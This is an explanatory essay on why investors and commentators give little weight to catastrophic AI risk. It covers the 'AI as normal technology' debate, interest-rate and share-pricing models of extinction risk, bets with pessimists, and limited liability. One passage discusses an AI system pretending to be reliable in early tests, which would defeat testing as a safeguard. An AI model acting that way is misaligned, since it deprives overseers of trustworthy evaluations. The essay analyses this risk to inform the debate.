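# Why investors and commentators discount catastrophic risk from AI: the incentives and the evidence for them

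## What is to be explained, and the rival explanations

Some of the people who build advanced AI say it could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity, and investors are paying record sums for shares in the companies that build it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warning that the leading AI companies are "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's first public share sale raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to ABC News's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

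Warnings also come from people who still work at AI companies, not only from those who are leaving. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that humanity could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, though he added that he strongly believes a good outcome is possible, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Investors often worry about AI shares for reasons other than loss of control. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, blamed recent falls in AI shares on fear of a bubble and doubt about whether AI spending will earn a return. Her comment is only an example, because reporters choose which remarks to print, and it doesn't show how common these worries are among investors.

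### Terms and people

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, which most people may still survive. Existential risk means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The difference matters to an investor because courts, creditors and share prices would still exist after a catastrophe but not after extinction.

What counts as existential risk also matters for reading people's estimates. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity, put the chance of "doom" by 2050 at "literally zero" in a debate with Liron Shapira, who published it as *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He also gave a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for a silicon substrate by then. Many people would count that as existential risk, which would make his estimate 5%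 by their definition.

The word *discount* has two meanings here. Discounting a risk means giving it less weight in prices, decisions or public statements than one's evidence supports. In finance, discounting means converting a future payment to its value today, using a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 10% a year, $100 due in thirty years is worth about $5.70 now. At that rate, a company expected to earn level profits for ever would lose under 6% of its value if its profits stopped after year thirty. The loss would be larger if profits were growing, because more of the company's value would come from later years. So an investor who completely believes the warnings, and expects the disaster in the late 2050s, could pay nearly full price for a company with level profits without underweighting the risk.

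To say that someone discounts a risk also implies that they give it too little weight. If the risk is tiny, an investor who ignores it is not discounting it. It is safer to start from the observation that investors and many commentators give the possibility of catastrophe low weight, because whether they give it too little is part of the dispute.

"Investor" covers people in quite different positions. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies and live off the few that grow enormously. Public fund managers hold listed shares on behalf of savers. Analysts advise on shares, mostly without staking their own money. Lenders collect fixed interest and lose when the borrower fails, so they have no part in a spectacular success. Corporate backers are often suppliers as well: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several others bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private placement beside the public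 sale, by the account in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). (That placement also settles a quibble about the record. SpaceX, Elon Musk's conglomerate, had raised $75 billion in June and ended with $85.7 billion after an option to sell extra shares, so Anthropic needs the private money to come out ahead on the final count.)

Commentators are the columnists, broadcasters and academics who take part in public debate about AI, along with investors who publish or speak in public, so the two groups overlap. According to WGCU, Brad Gerstner, chief executive of Altimeter Capital and an early investor in Anthropic, told a conference three days before the shares began trading that the offering was one of the best ways to invest in AI applications.

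### Four explanations

Take a fund manager who holds AI shares and never mentions extinction. There are at least four accounts of what is going on.

She may simply be right. The risk really is small, she gives it the weight it deserves, and incentives have nothing to explain.

An investor may think the risk is large but see nothing useful to do about it. If she sells her shares, someone else buys them and the research continues. And no trade would pay out after extinction. Her portfolio then looks the same as that of someone who thinks the risk is zero.

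Incentives may change what an investor or commentator says and does without changing her beliefs. In this explanation, she takes the warnings seriously but keeps quiet because she expects clients or employers to punish her for repeating them. The oil industry offers a corporate version of this. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an October 2026 opinion column in ITWeb, includes among its historical parallels research on a major fossil fuel producer whose public statements contradicted its own internal climate projections.

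Or incentives may have changed what she believes. In this explanation, called motivated belief, her views have shifted towards what is pleasant or profitable to think, and she sincerely finds the reassuring arguments convincing.

These four managers are hard to tell apart from outside, so the evidence has to come from changing their circumstances. In private, with no client listening, a manager who has merely been keeping quiet should give a higher estimate of the risk than she gives on television, whereas one who has convinced herself that the risk is low should give the same low estimate. If what a manager stands to gain changes, her belief should shift if it is motivated but not if it rests on evidence. A manager held back by powerlessness should support a remedy that works only if everyone joins, such as a law that binds every AI company. More than one of these explanations can be true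 at once, and the mix may differ between lenders and columnists.

### The case that the risk is small

The best-known statement of this side of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still consider AI important. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent (far beyond human ability).

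They argue first that AI spreads slowly, because a new method has to become a product, people have to take up the product, and organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where errors are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

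Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. They would rather break it at the first step by limiting how much power any AI system gets, using audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security rule that gives each program only the access its task needs. They expect market forces to provide much of this control, since badly controlled AI makes little business sense, with regulation filling the gaps. People who fear superintelligence, by contrast, mostly assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals.

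That leaves misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true odds were already either 0% or 100%, and further measurement settled the question. A forecast of nuclear war is different, because no observation today can reveal how the next decade will unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the standard story of a machine that takes an order too literally and wrecks the world, since such a machine would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

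A system that only pretended to be reliable would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this objection by saying that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, they argue, and better AI also improves detection. This is the weakest step in the argument. Early testing protects people only if behaviour in tests predicts later behaviour, and a deceptive system would break that link, so the argument depends heavily on detection keeping up with deception.

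Finally, they argue that nobody can justify a probability estimate for AI catastrophe. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and poker players have an exact model of the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Because they consider such estimates unfounded, they prefer *resilience*, meaning measures that help society absorb harm whatever its source, to policies that rest on a disputed number.

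Little of this amounts to a low estimate of the risk. The argument that nobody can justify an estimate of 10% applies equally to an estimate of zero. Narayanan and Kapoor have "not tried to quantify probabilities". They describe what they take to be the median outcome, and they leave military AI out of the analysis. Gradual, manageable change could be the median outcome even if the chance of disaster were 5% or 20%.

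Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified the limits of their argument. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their point about slow economic change but rejected their calm about risk, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), separating two arguments that readers had conflated. Slow adoption explains why jobs will not vanish overnight, but it does not protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and they point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which outperformed unaided humans for years, were free to anyone,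 and became a mainstay of defence. They also concede that the transition will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger.

Two months later, in a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not "losing sleep" over it. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he told *Persuasion* that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about", but that many bottlenecks stand in the way.

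Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interest. A writer who posts as oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that such predictions have proved false or soon will, and names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic danger. The writer grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

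This argument also fits poorly with the views of some investors who might want to use it, because it presents AI as safe partly on the grounds that AI will transform the economy slowly. Someone who pays a high price for Anthropic because they expect AI to remake every industry within a few years cannot also rely on decades of gradual adoption without explaining why the profits would arrive quickly and the dangers would not. Prakash Narayanan, who expects self-improving AI within a year, reaches his estimate of zero for different reasons. He told Shapira that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a market with many players will keep any single AI from taking control of the future.

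### Why motive does not settle truth

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) treats existential risk as real in principle but remote. It discloses that Meta, which builds AI models, is a donor to the Brookings Institution, and states that donations do not influence the findings. Even if the donation did influence the judgement, that would not show whether the risk is remote, which depends on what AI systems can do. The commentary relied on claims about capabilities, including the claim that models no longer showed the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023. Anyone can check that claim against later models without considering who funds Brookings, and later evidence counts against it. By July 2026 even Narayanan was describing capabilities in software engineering and AI research as "advancing very rapidly".

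A person's motives affect how much their word should count as evidence. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and an analyst whose firm earns fees from AI share sales calls the technology safe. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that such an analyst would say this 95% of the time if AI were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader should move from 5% to about 4.7%. The reassurance is very weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to go above 5%. Testimony against the analyst's own interest would be stronger evidence. If the same analyst called the technology dangerous, which on these numbers happens 10% of the time when it is dangerous and 5% when it is not, the reader should move from 5% to about 9.5%.

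All of this applies equally to the people who give the warnings. The ITWeb column argues that talk of superintelligence is commercially useful because it makes the product sound unstoppable, draws attention away from present performance, and lets companies pose as indispensable advisers on their own regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently set out five things that AI legislation should include, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* (2026). This could be candour or an attempt to write the rules for competitors, but neither motive would show whether the proposals are sound. The column's historical parallels also weaken its suspicion, since tobacco and oil companies worked to play down harm.

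The same accusation is easily made in the other direction. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true", and admits to sharing the wish. That wish may well explain some of the essay's readership, but it is no objection to the argument about dynamos.

### Three questions for the evidence

Motive cannot show who is right about AI. The useful questions are whether the incentives exist, whether they change what people buy, sell, publish or leave unsaid, and whether they change what people believe.

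Evidence that answers one of these questions often leaves the others open. An economic model can show that a shareholder would gain from ignoring a danger, but not that any shareholder actually ignores it. Share prices reflect trades, and traders who feel powerless can produce the same price as traders who feel safe. Surveys measure belief more directly, provided that people answer candidly. Experiments are the cleanest test, because researchers can assign stakes at random and see whether beliefs shift to match, but they usually involve small sums and questions far removed from extinction.

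Gerstner's remark about the Anthropic offering shows how wide the gaps are. An early investor gains from a high share price, so the incentive exists. Testing whether it changed what he said would require comparing him with people who know the industry equally well but hold none of the shares. Even that comparison would not show whether it changed what he believes, because a sincere enthusiast and a salesman would have told the conference the same thing.

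## Theory: why betting on extinction does not pay

One of the four fund managers described above believes the warnings but keeps her AI shares because no trade would pay her after extinction. Economic theory makes her reasoning precise. It also shows that expecting extinction could still affect prices, mainly by changing how much people save and therefore interest rates.

### The missing payoff

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. A bank offers her a contract that pays $1 million if that happens. To value it, she multiplies the chance of payment by how much use the money would be to her. It would be no use, because she, her heirs and everyone at the bank would be dead. The contract would still be worth nothing to her if she raised her estimate to 90%.

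Betting against AI shares does not pay either. In a short sale, a trader borrows a share, sells it and promises to buy it back later, hoping that the price will have fallen. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth $200 in ten years if humanity survives. A trader who shorts it loses $100 if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, she has no market in which to buy the share back and no use for any gain. Buying the share doubles her money in every future in which she can spend it. A trader who fears extinction therefore buys the share, as does a colleague who thinks the risk is zero.

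Andrews and Farboodi (2026) give the general version of the argument in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. An asset's price is the expected value of its future payoffs, with each dollar weighted by how much investors will want it in the circumstances where it arrives. A dollar gets a high weight in a depression, but a weight of zero after extinction or in a world so abundant that everyone could have whatever they wanted. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date therefore depends only on the futures in which money still matters.

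If a bond will pay $100 in ten years and a share will be worth $200 on the same day, an investor who sees no danger values them at $100 and $200, ignoring interest. An investor who sees a 30% chance of extinction before then values them at $70 and $140. Both think one share is worth two bonds, so neither has a reason to swap one for the other. This holds only if the dates match, because a danger that recurs every year reduces the value of distant income more than that of next year's income, which is how hazard rates enter company valuations.

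### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A bet on catastrophe can pay, however, if people survive to collect. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid for a month and governments responded by banning further AI development, AI shares might fall from $100 to $30. A trader who had bought a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price, could then sell at $90 and gain $60 a share, less the cost of the option. That potential profit would give her a reason to buy the option if she feared such an event, and her buying would push up its price, signaling the danger to everyone else.

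Something like this may have happened during the Cuban missile crisis. *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, mentions research which found that shares did worse if the company was headquartered in a city that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. An investor in a safer place could expect to outlive a company in a targeted city, so she had reason to prefer shares in companies based in safer places.

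Hedges become less reliable as disasters get larger, even well short of extinction, because the sellers of put options can go bankrupt and exchanges can close. Still, calm share prices are better evidence about the risk of moderate AI disasters than about the risk of extinction, since traders who feared a moderate disaster could have made money by betting on it, and their trades would have moved prices.

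### Saving and the interest rate

A trader who expects extinction can still spend her money before it happens. If enough people did so, borrowers would compete for a smaller pool of savings, and interest rates would rise.

The size of the effect comes from asking when a person is indifferent between spending a dollar today and lending it for a year. Lending earns the real interest rate *r*, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. Against that, the lender has reasons to prefer the dollar now:

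- She is impatient, and marks down next year's enjoyment at a yearly rate *ρ*.
- She may not be there. The hazard rate *h* is the chance per year that a catastrophe, here extinction, happens if it has not happened yet.
- She expects to be richer. If her consumption grows at a rate *g*, an extra dollar next year will mean less to her, and *γ* measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At *γ* = 1, a person with 2% more to spend values an extra dollar about 2% less.

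She is indifferent when the interest exactly compensates her for all of this:

1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*γ* / (1 − *h*)

For small rates, this is close to a simple sum:

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and *γ* = 1, the real rate is 3%. A 1% yearly hazard of extinction raises it to about 4% (4.06% by the exact formula). This calculation uses a version of the Ramsey rule.

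The equation also implies that a risk of extinction can be hard to detect in interest rates. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is a hazard of about 0.35% a year, which would raise the rate from 3% to about 3.35%. Many other things move interest rates by that much. An even chance of extinction within ten years would raise the rate to about 10%, which would be easy to detect.

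The best evidence that people save less when they expect to die early comes from studies of individuals. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. In a separate experiment there, researchers corrected overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy, and people then invested more in farming and livestock. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a person who expects an early death usually expects her family and country to continue, so these studies support the mechanism but don't show how a whole society would behave. Chow and colleagues found essentially no empirical research on interest rates and existential risk itself.

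### What low interest rates might mean

Chow and colleagues used this equation to ask what investors expected from AI. The "EMH" in their title is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. They considered transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect such AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill everyone. Either expectation should raise interest rates, yet the thirty-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction soon, or else that the market was badly wrong.

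They used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year after that. They assumed that its arrival would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year. Their model gave a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. They then varied the timing.

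| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Real interest rates had never exceeded 5% in their data, so they were confident that investors were not pricing in the shortest AI timelines. They were less sure about longer timelines, and they acknowledged that their model overestimated real rates even without AI.

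In this model, raising the chance that AI causes extinction when it arrives from 0% to 100% only moves the predicted real rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. A high real rate could therefore mean that investors expect AI to make them rich or that they expect it to kill them, and the rate alone would not be enough to tell which. A low rate is more informative because it is evidence against both.

Rates have since risen. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought the rise was probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. The rate has increased by about 1.15 points since the end of 2022, which is roughly the rise the model would predict from a 20% chance of transformative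 AI by 2043. AI may not have caused the increase, but the similarity shows how hard it is to infer a moderate expectation from one interest rate. Halperin said that even growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect this way, and he claims only that markets are not expecting something extreme soon. His argument is therefore little evidence against a 10% chance of extinction over thirty years.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops the post into an academic paper and tests whether the result holds in other models. A higher risk of death raises real interest rates in every kind of model it considers. Expected growth has a less consistent effect, and rates might not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or if a stream of new products keeps extra money as valuable as before. The paper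 also explains why share prices are a poor guide. Extinction risk lowers them, but the prospect of rapid growth can raise them by increasing profits or lower them by increasing the rate at which investors discount those profits.

### Who would move the rate?

The argument relies on somebody noticing the danger and acting on it. A commenter on the original post doubted that anyone had. The commenter argued that prices combine what traders think, and that a search of trading firms' internal messages would turn up no estimates of when transformative AI will arrive and how it will affect interest rates. If nobody with enough money has thought about the question, prices contain no information about it.

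Chow and colleagues had already argued in the post that skilled traders are unlikely to pass up so much profit. They estimated that if long-term rates were three percentage points too low, $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. They also gave examples of market prices that seemed to reflect information before it was public. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, traders seem to have identified the responsible company before any definitive information came out. When the United States tested its first hydrogen bombs, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although nobody had announced that the bombs used lithium.

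These examples are limited evidence about extinction, because in each one the traders who guessed correctly lived to collect. When a mispriced asset will pay out in a world that survives, a few well-informed traders can borrow heavily and buy or sell until the price is right, making money as they do. Someone who expects extinction, by contrast, has to correct the interest rate by consuming more. A billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion a year would make little difference beside the $17 trillion of US government bonds then in private hands. A large share of the world's savers would have to be convinced before their spending moved the rate.

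A trader who expects extinction could still profit by shorting long-term bonds if other people become frightened before the end. If their fear pushed up interest rates, bond prices would fall. Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. They called this trade "get rich or die trying", and argued that refusing it requires believing both that AI will kill everyone almost overnight and that investors will not see it coming.

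That reply works against a pessimist who expects years of visible danger, but it is weaker against one who is unsure of the timing. The trade can lose money for a decade before it pays off, and brokers demand cash when a position loses money. Chow and colleagues accept that a trader could be forced to close her position before the market corrected. Any gains would also arrive late, with perhaps little time left to enjoy them. So a pessimist can make the trade, but its expected value to her could be small even if she is right about AI.

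A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that analysts are paid to find out which of two shares is the better buy. No firm will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings on a holiday. On this account, the industry is silent because there is no demand for the research, and it would be silent whether the risk was large or small.

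### Milder disasters push rates down

In Chow and colleagues' model, transformative AI leads either to extinction or to growth of 30% a year. Critics objected that misaligned AI might leave most people alive but much poorer, and that successful AI might speed up growth by far less than the model assumes. These middle cases matter because people save more when they expect a disaster that they will survive.

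Robert Barro's 2006 work is the usual reference on rare disasters. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in models of this kind, some assets keep paying when people have little to consume. Each dollar from a safe asset is then especially valuable, so fear of disaster raises the price of safe bonds and lowers the interest rate.

Extinction is a different case in such a model, because it removes the person who would have wanted the dollar. The two effects fit into one equation. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys a fraction *b* of everyone's consumption:

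*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg* − *p*[(1 − *b*)^(−*γ*) − 1]

The last term measures how much more a dollar is worth to a survivor than to someone in normal times. If the real rate starts at 3%, as before, and *γ* = 1, a 1% yearly hazard of extinction raises it to 4%. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that halves consumption lowers it to 2%, because a dollar would be worth twice as much after the disaster. If investors fear both, the rate is 3%, the same as if they feared neither.

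A 1% chance of a 90% loss lowers the interest rate by nine percentage points, and the fall grows without limit as the loss approaches 100%. Yet a 1% chance that nobody survives raises the rate. These figures assume that the government still pays its debts after the disaster, which is hard to believe when losses are that large. But the risk of a moderate loss also lowers the rate, so a low rate does not show that investors are calm. Chow and colleagues said in their original post that survivable disasters probably lower rates, and they listed disaster risk among the things that future models should include.

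Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that the interest-rate argument treats "economic growth" as one thing. If the gains go to a small group, most people may have good reason to keep saving. Chow and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that rich investors have more influence on prices, so their wish to spend early would dominate, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without reaching most of the economy.

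The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled unequal gains twice and obtained opposite results. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that a household's wealth when transformative AI is invented decides how much automated labour the household will control, and finds that this would substantially raise interest rates before the technology arrives. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, AI can shift wealth towards owners of risky assets, and if the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose out, they will want more of those bonds.

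Companies' own spending also suggests that some people expect rapid growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Either their executives expect faster growth than buyers of government bonds do, or some other force, such as precautionary saving, is holding interest rates down. The falls in bond yields that Andrews and Farboodi measured around the release of new AI models are ambiguous in the same way.

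### AI shares as insurance

Worry about AI may give an investor a reason to buy AI shares. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) considers a sudden jump in AI's abilities that makes the economy as a whole richer but the typical investor poorer, because the gains go to founders and other owners of private AI companies. She can't buy stakes in those companies, but she can buy the closest substitute, listed AI shares, which would rise just when she needed the money.

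In Chen's main example, the jump raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI shares more than triple, while those from other shares rise by 20%. Chen sets *γ* at 4, which makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable to the household after the jump as before. With a 1% yearly chance of the jump and no risk of extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. Some of that gap comes from the faster average growth of AI dividends rather than from fear of the jump, but Chen finds that most of it would disappear if households could buy the private stakes.

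If one in five of these jumps instead kills everyone, AI shares fall to 20.5 times dividends and other shares to 12. AI shares lose more because their buyers were paying for insurance against a jump they would survive, and that insurance is useless if the jump kills them. Fear of extinction therefore lowers the price of AI shares, even in a model where fear of AI raises it.

The way the paper was written affects how far to trust it. AI agents wrote everything after the preface, working from Chen's outline and a set of automated tests, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand. Chen says in the preface that one proposition, about whether households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the share-price results do not depend on it. He also notes that the model treats consumption after extinction as zero, and that treating it as undefined would be cleaner. The equations above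 show why, since a living person with almost nothing would value a dollar enormously and a dead person would not value it at all.

The comparison with real markets is loose. Chen points to the rise of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index relative to the wider American market, which could equally reflect higher earnings or enthusiasm. The model shows only that two investors could hold the same AI shares at the same high price, one because she is excited and the other because she is afraid of losing her job. A high price for Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that its shareholders think AI is safe.

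### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A bet on the end of the world can work if the pessimist gets the money upfront. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan paid first, and Yudkowsky has to pay back a larger sum if the world is still there on the agreed date.

Such a bet is a loan, and the odds set the interest rate. Suppose (with invented stakes) that the pessimist receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years, after inflation, which amounts to borrowing at about 7.2% a year. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, he expects to repay only $80. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees an even chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest. She expects to pay back $5, and the loan would stay attractive until the interest rate reached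 100%.

But a pessimist who can borrow from a bank has little reason to bet. At a real rate of 4%, a ten-year loan of $100 costs him about $148 to repay, and the bank won't collect after extinction either. Taking the bet at $200 makes sense only if banks refuse him or he wants to prove his sincerity publicly. Banks do refuse people who plan to spend the money and have no income to repay it, and most long loans require payments along the way. Any pessimist can therefore gain only a little, however certain he is.

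Chow and colleagues nevertheless recommend borrowing to pay for work on AI safety now. Unlike shorting bonds, borrowing does not depend on other investors recognizing the risk in time.

### Where the theory stops

If worried investors hold AI shares because betting on extinction doesn't pay, they should still save less for retirement, prefer long loans to short ones and spend sooner, even though their shareholdings look much like everyone else's. Someone who gives a high probability of extinction but still pays the maximum into a pension is either not acting on that estimate or saving in case extinction doesn't happen. Saving would be quite sensible if she put the risk at 10% over thirty years, because she would have a 90% chance of needing the pension.

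The lack of a payoff from betting on extinction doesn't explain why an investor would tell an audience that the danger is negligible, because she can describe the risk honestly and still keep her shares. It has even less to do with a columnist who owns no shares. It also doesn't explain a sincere belief that the risk is tiny, since the trader at the start of this section put it at 30% and bought the shares anyway.

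The theory also does not justify ignoring catastrophes that most people would survive. Other people would bear some of the losses, partly because of limited liability, but shareholders would bear the fall in share prices. An investor who foresaw that fall could sell the shares or buy protection, and live to spend the proceeds.

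## Theory: losses that fall on other people

An investor can avoid her own losses by selling AI shares before a crash or buying protection against one. She has no such financial reason to act against harm that falls only on other people. Limited liability often puts shareholders in this position, because they can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the company does. This lets people own small stakes in hundreds of companies without risking their homes on the conduct of any one of them. But when a company does more damage than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest.

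### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people and companies behave when they are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay all the damages they could owe. In Shavell's simplest example, someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can't collect more than he has, so he treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. He will do some dangerous things that he would avoid if he had to pay in full, and he will spend too little on safety when he does them.

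The same reasoning applies to an AI company (the numbers here are invented). A company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a powerful new system. There is a 90% chance that the release adds $200 billion to the company's value, and a 10% chance that it does $5 trillion of harm. Society as a whole expects to lose $320 billion:

0.9 × $200 billion − 0.1 × $5,000 billion = −$320 billion

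The owners can lose at most the $1 trillion that the company is worth, so they expect to gain $80 billion:

0.9 × $200 billion − 0.1 × $1,000 billion = +$80 billion

Owners who care only about money will want the release, even if they accept the 10% estimate. If the disaster would do $50 trillion of harm instead of $5 trillion, society's expected loss would rise to $4.8 trillion, but the owners would still expect to gain $80 billion. A share price can therefore correctly reflect the chance of a disaster but almost nothing about how bad it would be for everyone else.

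The same problem reduces safety spending. Suppose $100 billion of extra testing would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. The testing would be worth $260 billion to society, because it would avoid $250 billion of expected harm and make the gain slightly more likely. It would be worth only $60 billion to the owners, so they would not pay for it.

Shavell shows that larger companies take more care because they have more to lose. The owners of a company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, would expect to gain only $5 billion from the same gamble, compared with $179 billion for the owners of a $10 billion start-up. High valuations may therefore make the biggest AI companies more cautious than their smaller rivals, at least about disasters of this size.

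The sums above assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives companies that could not pay in full a stronger reason to take care, because meeting the standard frees them from all liability. If the law required the $100 billion of testing, the owners would expect to make $90 billion with it and $80 billion without it, so they would test. But the release would still be a bad bet for society, and the negligence rule gives the owners no reason to call it off. Courts would also have to decide how much care is enough, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

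The example leaves out benefits that the company cannot charge for. If a successful release also gave the public $400 billion of free benefits, such as cheaper medicine, society's expected net gain would be $40 billion. Limited liability therefore does not prove that AI companies take too much risk, but it does make their owners' willingness to go ahead poor evidence that going ahead is safe for anyone else.

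### If one company holds back

If the owners cancel the release on moral grounds and a rival releases an equivalent system, the rival's owners collect the $200 billion and society still expects to lose $320 billion. The cautious owners could end up worse off than if they had gone ahead, because a disaster might lead governments to shut down the whole industry, including their company. They would still face a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, but with no chance of the gain. A venture fund that refuses to back an AI company is in a similar position if another fund will supply the money.

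The economist James Miller gives a general form of this argument in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. He admires markets because they usually turn self-interest to public benefit, as when a baker earns more by making better bread. But markets do badly with externalities, which are the effects of a business on people who take no part in its transactions.

Miller starts with a baker who can compensate a few neighbours for his noise, then makes the problem harder. The baker can't bargain with everyone who breathes his smoke, but a city government can measure the smoke and limit it. If the pollution is global, governments have to agree with one another, and if the damage comes years later, politicians can leave it to their successors. Miller thinks AI has all of these difficulties, and people also disagree about whether it is harmful at all. He concludes that companies could keep racing even if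 everyone involved believed they were pushing humanity towards extinction and would give up a good deal of wealth to reduce the danger. A worried researcher can justify staying in her job because the company would replace her with someone nearly as good.

Elon Musk has similarly described "dragging my feet on AI and humanoid robotics" until he decided that the technology was coming whether he took part or not. Friedman (2025), who quotes him in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might prefer to slow down together but each fears that its rivals would exploit its caution.

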